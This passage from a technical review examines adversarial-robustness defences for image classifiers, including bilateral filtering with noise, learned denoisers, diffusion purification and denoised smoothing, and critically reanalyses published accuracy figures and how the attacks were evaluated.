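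After a first pass with a 5 by 5 window, the adversarially trained networks use 3 by 3 windows with $\sigma_s$ = 10 pixels and $\sigma_r$ = 0.05, or about 13 levels. In so small a window the distance weights are all close to 1, so colour decides almost everything. Here is one pass on a grey pixel with three neighbours, ignoring distance:

| | Pixel | Neighbours on the same surface | Neighbour across an edge | Pixel after filtering |
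|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100, 100 | 180 | 100 |
| Attack with alternating signs | 108 | 92, 92 | 180 | 100.4 |
| Attack with the same sign | 108 | 108, 108 | 180 | 108 |

A plain average would have changed the first pixel to 120 and blurred the edge. The bilateral filter removes nearly all of an attack that varies from pixel to pixel, but it removes none of an attack that changes a whole smooth patch by the same amount. An attacker who knows about the filter can change whole patches instead.

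The filter takes little computation. Ten passes take about 3.6 million arithmetic operations per image, compared with 10.5 billion for one forward pass through a medium-sized Wide ResNet.

### Earlier filters in adversarial training

Ratzlaff and Li (2018) had already used a bilateral filter in adversarial training, in *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*. They made the filter a differentiable first layer of the network, so both the training and test attacks could use its exact gradients. On CIFAR-10, their network kept 50.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with a published 45.6% for Mądry and colleagues' model.

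Their MNIST results cast doubt on that gain. The filtered network scored 95.5% under one-step FGSM and 98.0% under PGD, although PGD should be the stronger attack. PGD probably did not work properly against the filtered network, and the same problem may have inflated the CIFAR-10 figure.

Another approach filters the network's internal features instead of the image. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, 2019) combined adversarial training with blocks that filter these features, and reported 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet under ten-step PGD, compared with 27.9% in earlier work. Under 2,000-step PGD, accuracy was 42.6%. Facebook AI's *New feature-level denoising model improves adversarial robustness* lists the bilateral filter among the four operations tried in these blocks. The comparison with earlier work is between whole methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering,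 and neither test varied the amount of training data.

### Why noise and filters might complement each other

Stalder and colleagues argue that noise and filters stop attacks that exploit misclassified regions of different shapes. They assume that an attacker can reach any point within a ball of radius $r$ around an image. Some of these points are misclassified by the network but would not be by a person, and the size of the region they form is called the adversarial volume, $V_a$. Holding $V_a$ fixed, they ask which shape of region would make each defence least effective.

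1. A filter shrinks perturbations. If it multiplies them by $\lambda$, an attack succeeds only when the misclassified region comes within $\lambda r$ of the image. The cheapest way for the region to get that close is a thin filament reaching inward from the edge of the ball, which requires roughly $V_a > (1-\lambda)\,r\,S$, where $S$ is the smallest cross-section that the curvature of the decision boundary allows.
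2. Noise moves the attacked image in a random direction. It easily knocks the image out of a thin filament, but not out of a large compact blob surrounding it.
3. A region that defeats both must have a filament to get close to the image and a blob at the end of it. With a fixed volume, whatever goes into the filament is missing from the blob.

This is a reasonable motive for combining the two, but it relies on the strong assumptions that every image clearly belongs to one class, the network classifies every clean image confidently, and the filter leaves clean images unchanged. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that every real filter violates the last assumption. The filter must also shrink every perturbation, but the same-sign attack in the table above passes through it at full size.

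The size of the noise in the experiments doesn't fit the argument either. Across 3,072 colour values, the noise has a Euclidean length of about 9.9, whereas the longest perturbation allowed by a limit of 8/255 has a length of about 1.7. If the misclassified points all lay within that distance, the noise would almost always move the image beyond them, and noise alone would stop almost every attack. In practice it stops far fewer, so the misclassified regions must extend well beyond that distance.

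The theory also doesn't settle whether noise or filtering should come first, although filtering second should improve accuracy on clean images by removing some of the noise. Nor does it include the number of training images, so the claim that the method reduces the data needed rests entirely on the experiments.

### Results without adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues first tested each component with ordinary training, using the image classifier EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy without an attack, under ten-step APGD, and under 50-step PGD with EoT.

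| Pre-processor | Clean | APGD | PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |

The paper calls the combination "supralinear" because its gain is larger than the sum of the two separate gains. Under EoT, the filter alone adds 1.0 points and noise alone adds 11.8, for a sum of 12.8, while the combination adds 18.7. The same holds for four of the five attacks tested.

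Part of the supralinear effect may come from measuring accuracy in percentage points. When accuracy is close to zero, a defence can make attacks considerably harder and still leave almost all images misclassified. If the two separate effects added in log-odds, the combination would reach about 45% accuracy under EoT, far above the actual 18.9%. The starting figure of 0.2% is too uncertain for this calculation to be conclusive, but it shows that whether the effect is "supralinear" depends on the scale.

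An accuracy of 18.9% is also low for a defence, and the attack used to measure it averaged only two noise draws per step. Increasing the number of filter passes at test time from 10 to 50 brought accuracy to 30.8%. The same network kept 40.3% without a pre-processor when it was adversarially trained with a one-step attack, which takes little compute. The pre-processor did much better against one attack, Carlini and Wagner's method of searching for small Euclidean perturbations (56.6% versus 20.9%).

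On Imagenet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, adding noise and then filtering no longer gave a clear gain over noise alone. Under the same kind of EoT attack, with a limit of about 4/255, accuracy was 11.5% without a pre-processor, 28.1% with the filter, 36.1% with noise and 37.1% with noise followed by the filter. The last two differ by less than the spread between runs. Filtering before adding noise gave 39.1%, whereas on CIFAR-10 adding noise first gave the higher accuracy.

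Stalder and colleagues suspect that each component alone already achieves most of the possible gain. That is hard to reconcile with a clean accuracy of about 87%, which leaves about 50 points of room for improvement. The settings also differed. The noise had three times the variance, and the colour weighting was far looser, so the filter behaved more like an ordinary blur.

### Results with adversarial training

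The main experiments use Wide ResNets trained with TRADES and a ten-step PGD attack, on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with images from the diffusion model EDM. In a name such as WRN-28-10, the first number is the network's depth and the second its width. "20/80" means 20 filter passes in training and 80 at test time. Stalder and colleagues took the results in the two rows marked "published" from Bartoldson and colleagues.

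| Network | Filter passes | Unique synthetic images | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | none | 1 million | 400 | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| WRN-28-4 | 10/50 | 1 million | 400 | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10 | none | 1 million | 400 | 88.96% | 61.60% | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 10/50 | 1 million | 400 | 87.70% | 68.56% | 63.68% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20/80 | 1 million | 400 | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
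| WRN-28-10 | none | 20 million | 2,400 | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 20/80 | 20 million | 2,400 | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 (published) | none | 150 million | 3,000 | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
| WRN-82-12 | 20/100 | 50 million | 3,000 | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| WRN-94-16 (published) | none | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

The networks without a pre-processor have no random component, so their standard AutoAttack scores are the right ones to compare with the EoT scores. In this comparison, the pre-processor adds between 2.1 points (WRN-28-10 with 10/50) and 6.5 points (the same network with 20/80 and longer training). Using more filter passes (20/80 instead of 10/50) raised the standard score by 1.0 point and the EoT score by 3.5, so standard AutoAttack understates their benefit.

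Even the EoT scores may be slightly high, because the usual EoT version of AutoAttack runs two variants of APGD and omits the other attacks. Counting only images that survive both versions of AutoAttack could lower the scores further.

### One million images against 20 million

The most favourable comparison for the pre-processor is on WRN-28-10. The model reached 67.2% under EoT with the pre-processor and one million synthetic images, compared with 64.40% without it on 20 million. The pre-processor therefore appears to reduce the number of images needed by a factor of twenty.

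But the network with 20 million images also trained six times as long. In Wang and colleagues' runs without a pre-processor, the longer training added about 3.5 points, while using many more unique images without training longer added only 1.2. So the pre-processor may have substituted for longer training more than for extra unique images.

Those runs also show that the 64.40% baseline is low. Wang and colleagues reached 67.30% with the same architecture, number of synthetic images and number of epochs. Stalder and colleagues noticed that their reproductions fell short of published results but could not explain why. One possible cause is the proportion of real images, which was 30% in Stalder and colleagues' listed settings and 20% in Wang and colleagues' long run.

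The pre-processed network trained on one million images matches the published baseline trained on 20 million but doesn't beat it. That would still be an impressive saving in images and computation. Stalder and colleagues argue that their pre-processor might do better with an exact copy of the other group's code, which is possible but untested.

### The largest model

The best pre-processed model scores 74.32% under standard AutoAttack, 0.61 points above the 73.71% record set without a pre-processor. Because the defence is random, the relevant comparison is under EoT, where the model scores 73.00%, 0.71 points below that record. MeanSparse scores higher than both models, at 75.28%.

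How much less data the best model used depends on what one counts:

| | Best pre-processed model | Published WRN-82-12 | 73.71% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 178 million | 178 million | 366 million |
| Unique synthetic images | 50 million | 150 million | 300 million |
| Presentations | 150 million | 150 million | 500 million |
| Robust accuracy (EoT where random) | 73.00% | 71.41% | 73.71% |

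The paper claims to use six times less synthetic data, which is consistent with the 300 million unique images used for the 73.71% model. However, its results table lists 500 million for that model, which is the number of image presentations during training. When presentations are compared for both models, the saving is a little over threefold, and much of it comes with a small drop in robust accuracy and a smaller network.

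The published WRN-82-12 is a better control, since it has the same architecture and the same number of image presentations. The pre-processed version scored 1.6 points higher with a third of the unique images. But no network was trained on the same 50 million images without the pre-processor. Such a network might have done nearly as well as the published one, because additional unique images add little once there are tens of millions. The two runs also used different generators and different shares of real photographs (about 30% against 12.5%).

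The scaling law from Bartoldson and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much extra data alone would produce the same 1.6-point gain. A network of this size trained on 150 million images would need nearly three times as many, or about 430 million, each shown once. If the pre-processor accounted for the whole difference, it would reduce the data requirement substantially, though by less than sixfold.

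Clean accuracy fell from 93.04% to 90.12%. Stalder and colleagues attribute most of this drop to small differences in training and to using only a third of the synthetic data. If they are right about the data, the pre-processor offset the effect of having fewer synthetic images on robust accuracy but not on clean accuracy.

Each Wide ResNet result comes from a single run, because training took too much compute to repeat. This is a minor weakness for gains of several points, since repeated runs of this kind have differed by about a tenth of a point. A larger weakness is that Stalder and colleagues did not report robust accuracy on the training images, so we can't tell whether the pre-processor narrows the generalisation gap or helps in some other way. Fresh noise changes each image every time the network trains on it, which could make memorisation harder, but this is a guess. All their adversarially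 trained Wide ResNets also used at least a million synthetic images, so the results don't show what the pre-processor would do with the original 50,000 photographs alone.

### The saving in computation

Stalder and colleagues also fitted straight lines relating robust accuracy $A$, in percent, to training computation $C$, in arithmetic operations:

$$A = 3.25\,\log C + 8.53 \;\text{ (with the pre-processor)}, \qquad A = 4.21\,\log C - 14.98 \;\text{ (earlier work)}.$$

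The pre-processed networks start higher but improve more slowly, so the lines meet. The two formulas are equal at $\log C$ = 24.5 and an accuracy of about 88%, where the pre-processor would save no computation.

The lines reproduce the measured accuracies only if the logarithm has base 10. Stalder and colleagues used base $e$ when they converted accuracy back into computation, which makes the saving look smaller. They report that earlier methods need two to eight times as much computation. With base 10, the same lines give about 19 times as much at 70% accuracy, 8 times at 75% and 4 times at 80%.

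These figures are too favorable because the fit uses standard AutoAttack. The next table shows how many times as much computation earlier methods would need, according to the fitted line, to match each pre-processed network under each version of the attack.

| Pre-processed network | To match AutoAttack score | To match EoT score |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 10/50, 400 epochs | 37 times | 2.6 times |
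| WRN-28-10, 10/50, 400 epochs | 12 times | 0.9 times |
| WRN-28-10, 20/80, 400 epochs | 22 times | 6 times |
| WRN-28-10, 20/80, 2,400 epochs | 24 times | 7 times |
| WRN-82-12, 20/100, 3,000 epochs | 8 times | 4 times |

Averaging over the noise removes most of the apparent saving, and all of it for one network. The networks with the most filter passes keep a four- to sevenfold saving, which is close to the paper's claim but reached in a different way.

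The rate at which the advantage shrinks is uncertain. The slopes differ by 0.96, with a combined stated error of about 0.52, so the lines might be nearly parallel. An accuracy of 88% is also far outside the measured range. For WRN-28-10, the gain under EoT was 5.6 points after the short run and 6.5 after the long one, so more training did not reduce it. The gain for WRN-82-12 may be smaller partly because its baseline came from another group, whose code produces stronger networks.

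Stalder and colleagues accept that returns diminish and suggest two reasons. Robust accuracy may have a ceiling near 90%, which leaves the best models less room to improve. Alternatively, large networks trained for a long time may learn something like the filter by themselves, so the pre-processor would only help early in training. Adversarially trained MNIST networks similarly learned thresholds by themselves, but nobody has yet looked for learned bilateral filters inside a large robust network.

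### A custom attack

To check for gradient masking, Stalder and colleagues designed an attack called TABPDA, for "true average" BPDA. It searches for perturbations on images that have passed through the bilateral filters but have no added noise. They reason that because the noise averages to zero, the filtered image without noise is the pre-processor's average output, so the attack can use it directly instead of averaging many draws.

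This would be exact for a filter with fixed weights. A bilateral filter's weights depend on colour differences, which noise changes, so the average of many filtered noisy images is not the same as one filtered clean image. The network's loss is not linear either. TABPDA is therefore a fast approximation that may find different adversarial examples from EoT, but is not guaranteed to be stronger. It also ran for at most ten steps.

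Pre-processed networks kept an advantage of at least 5.5 points under TABPDA and three other attacks at the usual perturbation limits. With larger perturbations, the advantage grew under the other three attacks but not under TABPDA. Stalder and colleagues concede that this extra advantage probably comes from gradient masking by the bilateral filter. They conclude that a substantial part of the gain at the usual limits is genuine, because it remains under TABPDA, which was designed to get around the masking.

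That seems right, though the AutoAttack results with EoT are better evidence, and they show a gain of only 2.1 to 4.1 points for networks with 10/50 filter passes. The concession also matters for training, because the PGD attack used to train these networks goes through the same filter and noise, so it too produces weaker perturbations than it should. Stalder and colleagues propose training with TABPDA instead, which takes about as much compute as PGD. If masking is wasting part of the training data, a better training attack could make the pre-processor more useful.

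### A replication and a follow-up

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, reproduced the noise and bilateral filter on a WRN-28-4 with one million synthetic images. The network averaged 59.40% accuracy over three runs under AutoAttack with EoT, using 20 noise draws per step. Stalder and colleagues had reported 62.36% for this network, and 58.28% without the pre-processor. If that baseline is comparable, the gain falls from 4.1 points to 1.1, but Ye and colleagues did not train their own baseline on the same million images without the pre-processor.

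Ye and colleagues make a much stronger claim for their own method, DIGN. It starts from a network adversarially trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and freezes its weights. It then trains small added modules, about 6% more parameters, to cope with Gaussian noise on the input, and applies 50 bilateral filter passes at test time. They report 76.11% accuracy under AutoAttack with EoT, up from 46.99% for TRADES training alone. If this result holds, a network with about six million parameters and no extra images would beat models trained on hundreds of millions of images.

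Several results suggest that the attacks failed to find adversarial examples that exist:

- Accuracy under 20-step PGD is 79.57%, barely below the clean accuracy of 82.31%. On Tiny-ImageNet the two differ by about one point.
- Square Attack lowered accuracy to 75.69%, while a 100-step gradient attack left 78.26%, one of the usual signs of masking.
- Before filtering, accuracy was still falling as the attack averaged more draws, from 74.90% with five draws to 68.67% with 30.

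Ye and colleagues measured the likely cause, which they present as the key feature of their method. DIGN's gradients for the same image under different noise draws are almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.00095, compared with 0.43 for the original network with only noise added. If all gradients have equal length and an average cosine of $c$, the ratio of noise to signal in an average of $K$ draws is $(1-c)/(Kc)$. For 20 draws, that is about 0.07 for the noise-only network and 52 for DIGN before filtering. Signal and noise would be equal at about 1,000 draws. Taking more steps can partly compensate, but 20 draws are probably far too few.

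With the filter in place, accuracy levelled off after ten draws, and it was 75.81% under an adapted version of TABPDA. Neither result rules out gradient masking, because a filter can hide gradients from an attack no matter how many draws the attack averages, and TABPDA does not account for the noise that the added modules learned to use. A more informative test would use hundreds or thousands of draws and adversarial examples made for the original frozen network.

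In the same study, Ye and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they adversarially trained a network from scratch on the original 50,000 photographs, with noise and the added modules but without the filter or synthetic images. It reached 45.95% under AutoAttack with EoT, about one percentage point less than TRADES without noise.

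## Learned denoisers and diffusion models as pre-processors

Thresholds and bilateral filters apply simple, hand-written rules. A learned pre-processor is trained on images, so it can learn much more detailed patterns, such as the texture of fur or the position of a truck's wheels. But this training requires data, so a learned pre-processor may only move the data requirement to another model, which may need adversarial training too.

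### Denoisers trained on adversarial examples

The obvious way to train a denoiser is to attack a classifier and train a second network to restore the original images from the adversarial ones. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put three such denoisers in front of adversarially trained classifiers. The attacks had full access to both the denoiser and the classifier. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD. The attack in the last column uses the rescaled loss from AutoAttack.

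| Denoiser | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, rescaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% | 43.27% |
| APE-G | 82.54% | 27.35% | 30.68% |
| HGD | 82.64% | 7.86% | 10.23% |
| NRP | 82.43% | 13.71% | 17.72% |
| JATP | 83.65% | 41.65% | 42.75% |
| JATP′ | 82.45% | 43.89% | 42.99% |

The three ordinary denoisers all made the classifier less robust, and HGD reduced its robustness by 35 points. Clean accuracy barely changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the loss.

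Zhou and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the denoisers were trained only on attacks against the classifier. Those images don't change as the denoiser changes, so the denoiser is never trained on attacks aimed at itself. Retraining APE-G and HGD on attacks against the whole system improved robustness considerably but did not restore it to the level of the classifier alone.

The other cause is that an attacker can fool a denoiser like any other neural network. In one test, denoising increased the average $\ell_1$ distance between the attacked images and the originals from 7.51 to 18.68. Some of that distance may be harmless blur, but the denoiser clearly wasn't restoring the originals.

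Their remedy, joint adversarial training (JATP), repeats three steps:

1. Attack the whole system, looking for the perturbation that most changes the classifier's internal features.
2. Pass the attacked image through the denoiser and then the classifier.
3. Update the denoiser, but not the classifier, to reduce the classification loss, the change in features and the pixel distance from the original.

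JATP′ adversarially trains a classifier and the denoiser together on the same photographs, then puts the trained denoiser in front of other classifiers. On three such classifiers, the denoiser changed accuracy under the two PGD attacks by between −1.0 and +0.6 points compared with no denoiser, so it added almost no robustness.

### Diffusion purification step by step

Diffusion purification takes adversarial examples out of training altogether. It uses a diffusion model that somebody trained to generate ordinary images, usually with an ordinary classifier behind it. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It works as follows:

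1. **Add noise.** The input $x$ becomes $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows.
2. **Run the reverse process.** The diffusion model estimates the noise in the image and removes a little of it, $t$ times over. The original sampler, DDPM, also adds a little fresh noise at each step. A faster one, DDIM, doesn't.
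3. **Classify** the result.

For CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise up to step 100 of 1,000. With the standard noise schedule, $\bar\alpha_{100}$ is about 0.90, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels out of 255. That is close to the 46 levels that Stalder and colleagues add before their bilateral filter.

The hope is that this much noise makes an attacked image look like a clean one, so that the reverse process treats both alike. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two remain too different for this to work. A rough calculation supports this argument. An attack that moves all 3,072 colour values by 8 levels has a Euclidean length of 8 × √3,072, or about 443 levels. Step 1 scales this to about 420. The noise along the direction of the attack has a standard deviation of only 41, so anyone who knew that direction could detect the attack as a shift of about ten standard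 deviations.

More noise would mask the attack better but also destroy more of the image. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for DiffPure on ImageNet at three noise settings. As the noise increased from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 of the full schedule, robust accuracy rose from 40.63% to 48.24% and then fell to 41.67%, while clean accuracy fell from 73.96% to 72.85% to 61.71%. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 and adds that short diffusion runs are easier to attack because their gradients are easier to compute.

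### How the first estimates fell

DiffPure's first results were competitive with adversarial training. But an attacker needs gradients through the whole reverse process, which take a lot of memory to compute, and the original evaluation approximated them. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned whether the usual attacks, often designed for adversarially trained models, were the strongest against purification. Later groups used PGD with EoT. Li and colleagues computed the full gradients, recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them all.

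| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Original evaluation, approximate gradients | 71.29% |
| PGD with EoT (Lee and Kim) | 51.13% |
| PGD with EoT, full gradients, 200 steps, 20 draws (Li and colleagues) | 45.83% |

The last figure comes from three runs on 512 test images. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so this particular attack had levelled off.

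Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, give a slightly different history: 70.64%, then 46.84%, then 45.83%. The first two belong to a smaller classifier, WRN-28-10, and the figures in the table to WRN-70-16. Their sequence makes the last two estimates look nearly identical. With the larger classifier, the better attack took off another five points. (Pei and colleagues print 56.84% where other papers have 46.84%, which looks like a misprint.)

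### Fixing the noise

In all of those attacks, the purifier draws fresh noise for every prediction. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduces a stricter test in which the attacker knows the exact noise the purifier will use. Liu and Wei report that accuracy drops to 16.8% under this test. In their own version, accuracy fell to 23.7%, compared with 71.9% under plain PGD and 59.3% with EoT. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, fixing the noise lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

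Liu and Wei treat the accuracy that remains when the noise is fixed as genuine and attribute the rest to gradient masking. They found that the perturbation from an EoT attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best perturbation for one fixed draw of noise, so EoT's perturbation seems to be far from the most damaging direction.

This may go too far. A real attacker can't know noise that the purifier hasn't drawn yet. If each draw has a different weak direction and no single perturbation works against most draws, the unpredictability itself protects the image and isn't just a failure of the attack. Nobody has separated the two effects. The fixed-noise figures are best read as measures of how well the purifier works without its randomness, and the EoT figures as upper limits on its accuracy when the noise is secret.

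Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, increasing the average Euclidean distance from 1.08 to 3.64. With the noise fixed, however, all the images in a small neighbourhood move together and end up closer to one another. At step 100, DDPM shrinks small differences between inputs to 23% of their size.

This shrinkage predicts robustness well. At step 10 the differences shrink only to 55%, and fixed-noise accuracy is 0.1%. At step 150 they shrink to 20%, and accuracy is 35.3%. A diffusion model therefore scales perturbations down, as Stalder and colleagues wanted their filter to do, but it also alters the picture somewhat.

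### Attacks from outside the usual setting

Purifiers look very strong against an attacker who ignores them. On SVHN, Li and colleagues made adversarial examples for an undefended classifier, and DiffPure still classified 91.49% of them correctly. But Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples using a small diffusion purifier, and these fooled eight other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average, even with perturbations held to half the usual limit. The attacker in these tests had the real classifier but not the real purifier, so keeping the purifier private gives little protection when similar ones are public.

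Other attacks drop the limit on each colour value. *TARO* (2026), which proposes its own diffusion purifier, includes tests with DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues. DiffBreak makes smooth, low-frequency changes and uses a measure of perceptual similarity to keep them inconspicuous. A version of DiffPure built on the diffusion model EDM had 0.0% accuracy against it. DiffBreak may change individual values by more than eight levels, so the accuracy at 8/255 could be higher. The result does show that a purifier can let broad, smooth changes through, as the bilateral filter does.

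### Newer purifiers

Li and colleagues' own purifier, ADBM, reintroduces adversarial training. They fine-tune a pre-trained diffusion model to turn a noisy attacked image into the clean original. They generate the perturbations with a three-step PGD attack on the classifier, which stays frozen. Fine-tuning takes 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the diffusion model's original training. It raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 47.7%, with both purifiers using the faster sampler. When the perturbations were made without the classifier, robust accuracy was 44.0%.

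Two more recent methods change how much noise is added. Pei and colleagues use the classifier's activations to find the regions it concentrates on, then add heavy noise there and light noise elsewhere. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise to the whole image and pulls each early reverse step back towards the input, offset by a small random amount. It stops pulling before the end because, when the pull continued throughout, the model rebuilt the attack along with the picture and robust accuracy was close to zero.

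Both groups tested on 512 CIFAR-10 images, using AutoAttack and 200-step PGD with 20 noise draws. The table shows results for the WRN-28-10 classifier, with the earlier methods' figures as Nguyen and colleagues list them.

| Defence | PGD (with EoT for purifiers) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.06% |
| Lee and Kim | 55.82% | 70.47% |
| Pei and colleagues | 59.38% | 80.45% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 59.52% | 71.09% |
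| Adversarial training with generated images (Gowal and colleagues) | 66.01% | 63.38% |

Adversarial training is still about four points ahead of the newer purifiers when compared on the lower figure in each row. The lower figure is the right one to use because AutoAttack is the weaker attack on every purifier here, by 12 to 21 points. Both papers compare results in the AutoAttack column, where the newer purifiers beat adversarial training.

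Even the lower figures may be too high. Pei and colleagues choose the heavily noised regions with a hard threshold, which passes no gradient, so an attack designed to shift those regions might succeed more often. Nguyen and colleagues leave testing against attacks tailored to their method for future work. Räber and colleagues made a similar criticism of Lee and Kim, who tested their improved purifier with the attack that had beaten its predecessor instead of designing a new one.

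The same doubt applies to Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet result of 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 4/255. They call it a record for both purification and adversarial training. The adversarially trained models they compare it with reach at most 39.11%, but the 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.69%.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, blur the input and then restore the detail with a pre-trained super-resolution model. They report an average 44-fold speed-up over existing diffusion defences. Part of their motivation is that converting finished adversarial images back to ordinary RGB values alone restored 38.25% accuracy. But an attacker who knows about the conversion can limit the search to images that survive it.

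### A robust pre-processor for a frozen model

People who use a very large pre-trained model may not have the resources to train it adversarially. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) freeze the large model and train a small auto-encoder to go in front of it. An auto-encoder compresses an image into a list of features and rebuilds the image from them. They train theirs on unlabelled images from the new task to rebuild each image accurately and to give a clean image and its attacked version similar features, distinct from those of other images. They then need labels only to train a final linear layer.

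They prove that the extra loss an attack can cause is at most

$$M_C\sqrt{2-2\tau\big(\ln(M+1)-L_{\text{con}}\big)},$$

where $L_{\text{con}}$ measures how far the auto-encoder falls short of the second aim, $M$ is the number of comparison images and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. $M_C$ limits how fast the final loss can change as the features change. That is the weak point, since in the full system everything after the features includes an ordinary frozen model, and such models often change their answer after a tiny change in input. The bound is only useful if $M_C$ is small.

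On CIFAR-10, the auto-encoder raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 1.19% to 40.31%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.56% to 79.31%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.05%, far higher than under PGD, so AutoAttack can't have been working properly. Accuracy under PGD fell from 47.99% after ten steps to 40.31% after 20, and might keep falling with more steps. On SVHN, a plain auto-encoder without adversarial training scored 93.43% after ten steps and 67.79% after 20, which also suggests that the attacks stopped too early.

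Liu and colleagues used a small two-class test, aeroplanes against cars, to compare the auto-encoder with adversarial training of the whole large model. Under 20-step PGD, full adversarial training reached 95.39% accuracy. The auto-encoder reached 80.28%, or 87.03% when the final layer was also adversarially trained. The auto-encoder takes much less computation, since adversarially fine-tuning the whole model was up to ten times slower than ordinary fine-tuning. But it still learns from attacked images, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether it needs fewer of them than full adversarial training does.

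### Denoising with a guarantee

One use of denoisers avoids the arguments about attacks. Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies them all and takes a vote. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would vote for the winning class, no perturbation of Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This holds for any classifier, but ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. Denoised smoothing therefore puts a denoiser between the noise and the classifier. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that a ready-made diffusion model can do this job well enough to give useful guarantees. Neither network needs adversarial training.

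The guaranteed radii are small compared with the attacks in the rest of this literature. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier gives 100,000 noisy copies the same label. With 99.9% confidence, $p$ is then at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. Doubling the noise would double the radius to 1.9, but only if the classifier still gave almost every copy the same label when the noise had a standard deviation of about 128 pixel levels. The denoiser and classifier must also run on every copy, and Li and colleagues consider this sampling a serious obstacle to practical use.

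### Where the data requirement goes

| Method | Pre-processor or generator learns from | What needs adversarial training | Extra work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training (Zhou and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | Classifier and denoiser | One pass through the denoiser |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 1 to 100 passes through the diffusion model |
| ADBM | CIFAR-10 | Diffusion model | 1 to 5 passes |
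| Auto-encoder for a frozen model | Unlabelled images of the task | Auto-encoder | One pass through the auto-encoder |
| Denoised smoothing | The diffusion model's training images | Nothing | Thousands of passes |
| Synthetic training images | CIFAR-10 | Classifier | None |

The case for needing less data is strongest for DiffPure, which uses only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with no synthetic images or adversarial training. But adversarial training on the same photographs alone has reached 60.07% robust accuracy, about 14 points above Li and colleagues' estimate for DiffPure. Nguyen and colleagues' best purifier matches adversarial training, at 60.01%, if that figure holds under stronger attacks.

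A diffusion model can also generate training images, the other purpose in the table. Li and colleagues tested both uses with a WRN-70-16 classifier, although the diffusion models were not identical. They attacked the adversarially trained classifier with AutoAttack and the purifiers with PGD plus EoT, using the stronger attack for each.

| Use of the diffusion model | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, limit 8/255 | $\ell_2$, limit 1 | $\ell_1$, limit 12 |
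|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 50 million training images | 93.25% | 70.72% | 28.98% | 8.48% |
| Cleaning test images (DiffPure) | 92.5% | 42.2% | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| Cleaning test images (ADBM) | 91.9% | 47.7% | 63.3% | 49.6% |

The adversarially trained classifier is more than 20 points better than either purifier against the attack it trained on, but far worse against the two kinds of attack it never saw. Purification can handle different kinds of attack because it makes no assumption about the shape of the perturbation, and this is a better argument for it than any saving in data. An adversarially trained model could also learn to resist several kinds of attack, but it would have to train on them.

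Synthetic images make training compute-intensive but don't slow prediction, whereas a purifier needs no new classifier but must run on every input. On one H100, a high-end graphics processor, Nguyen and colleagues measured 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture for their method, 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's version, which runs the diffusion model eight times. At those speeds, a million pictures would take about 12 days, 48 days and a year and a half. Using fewer reverse steps can cut this time sharply. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure was about as robust with one DDIM step (43.0%) as with five (42.2%).
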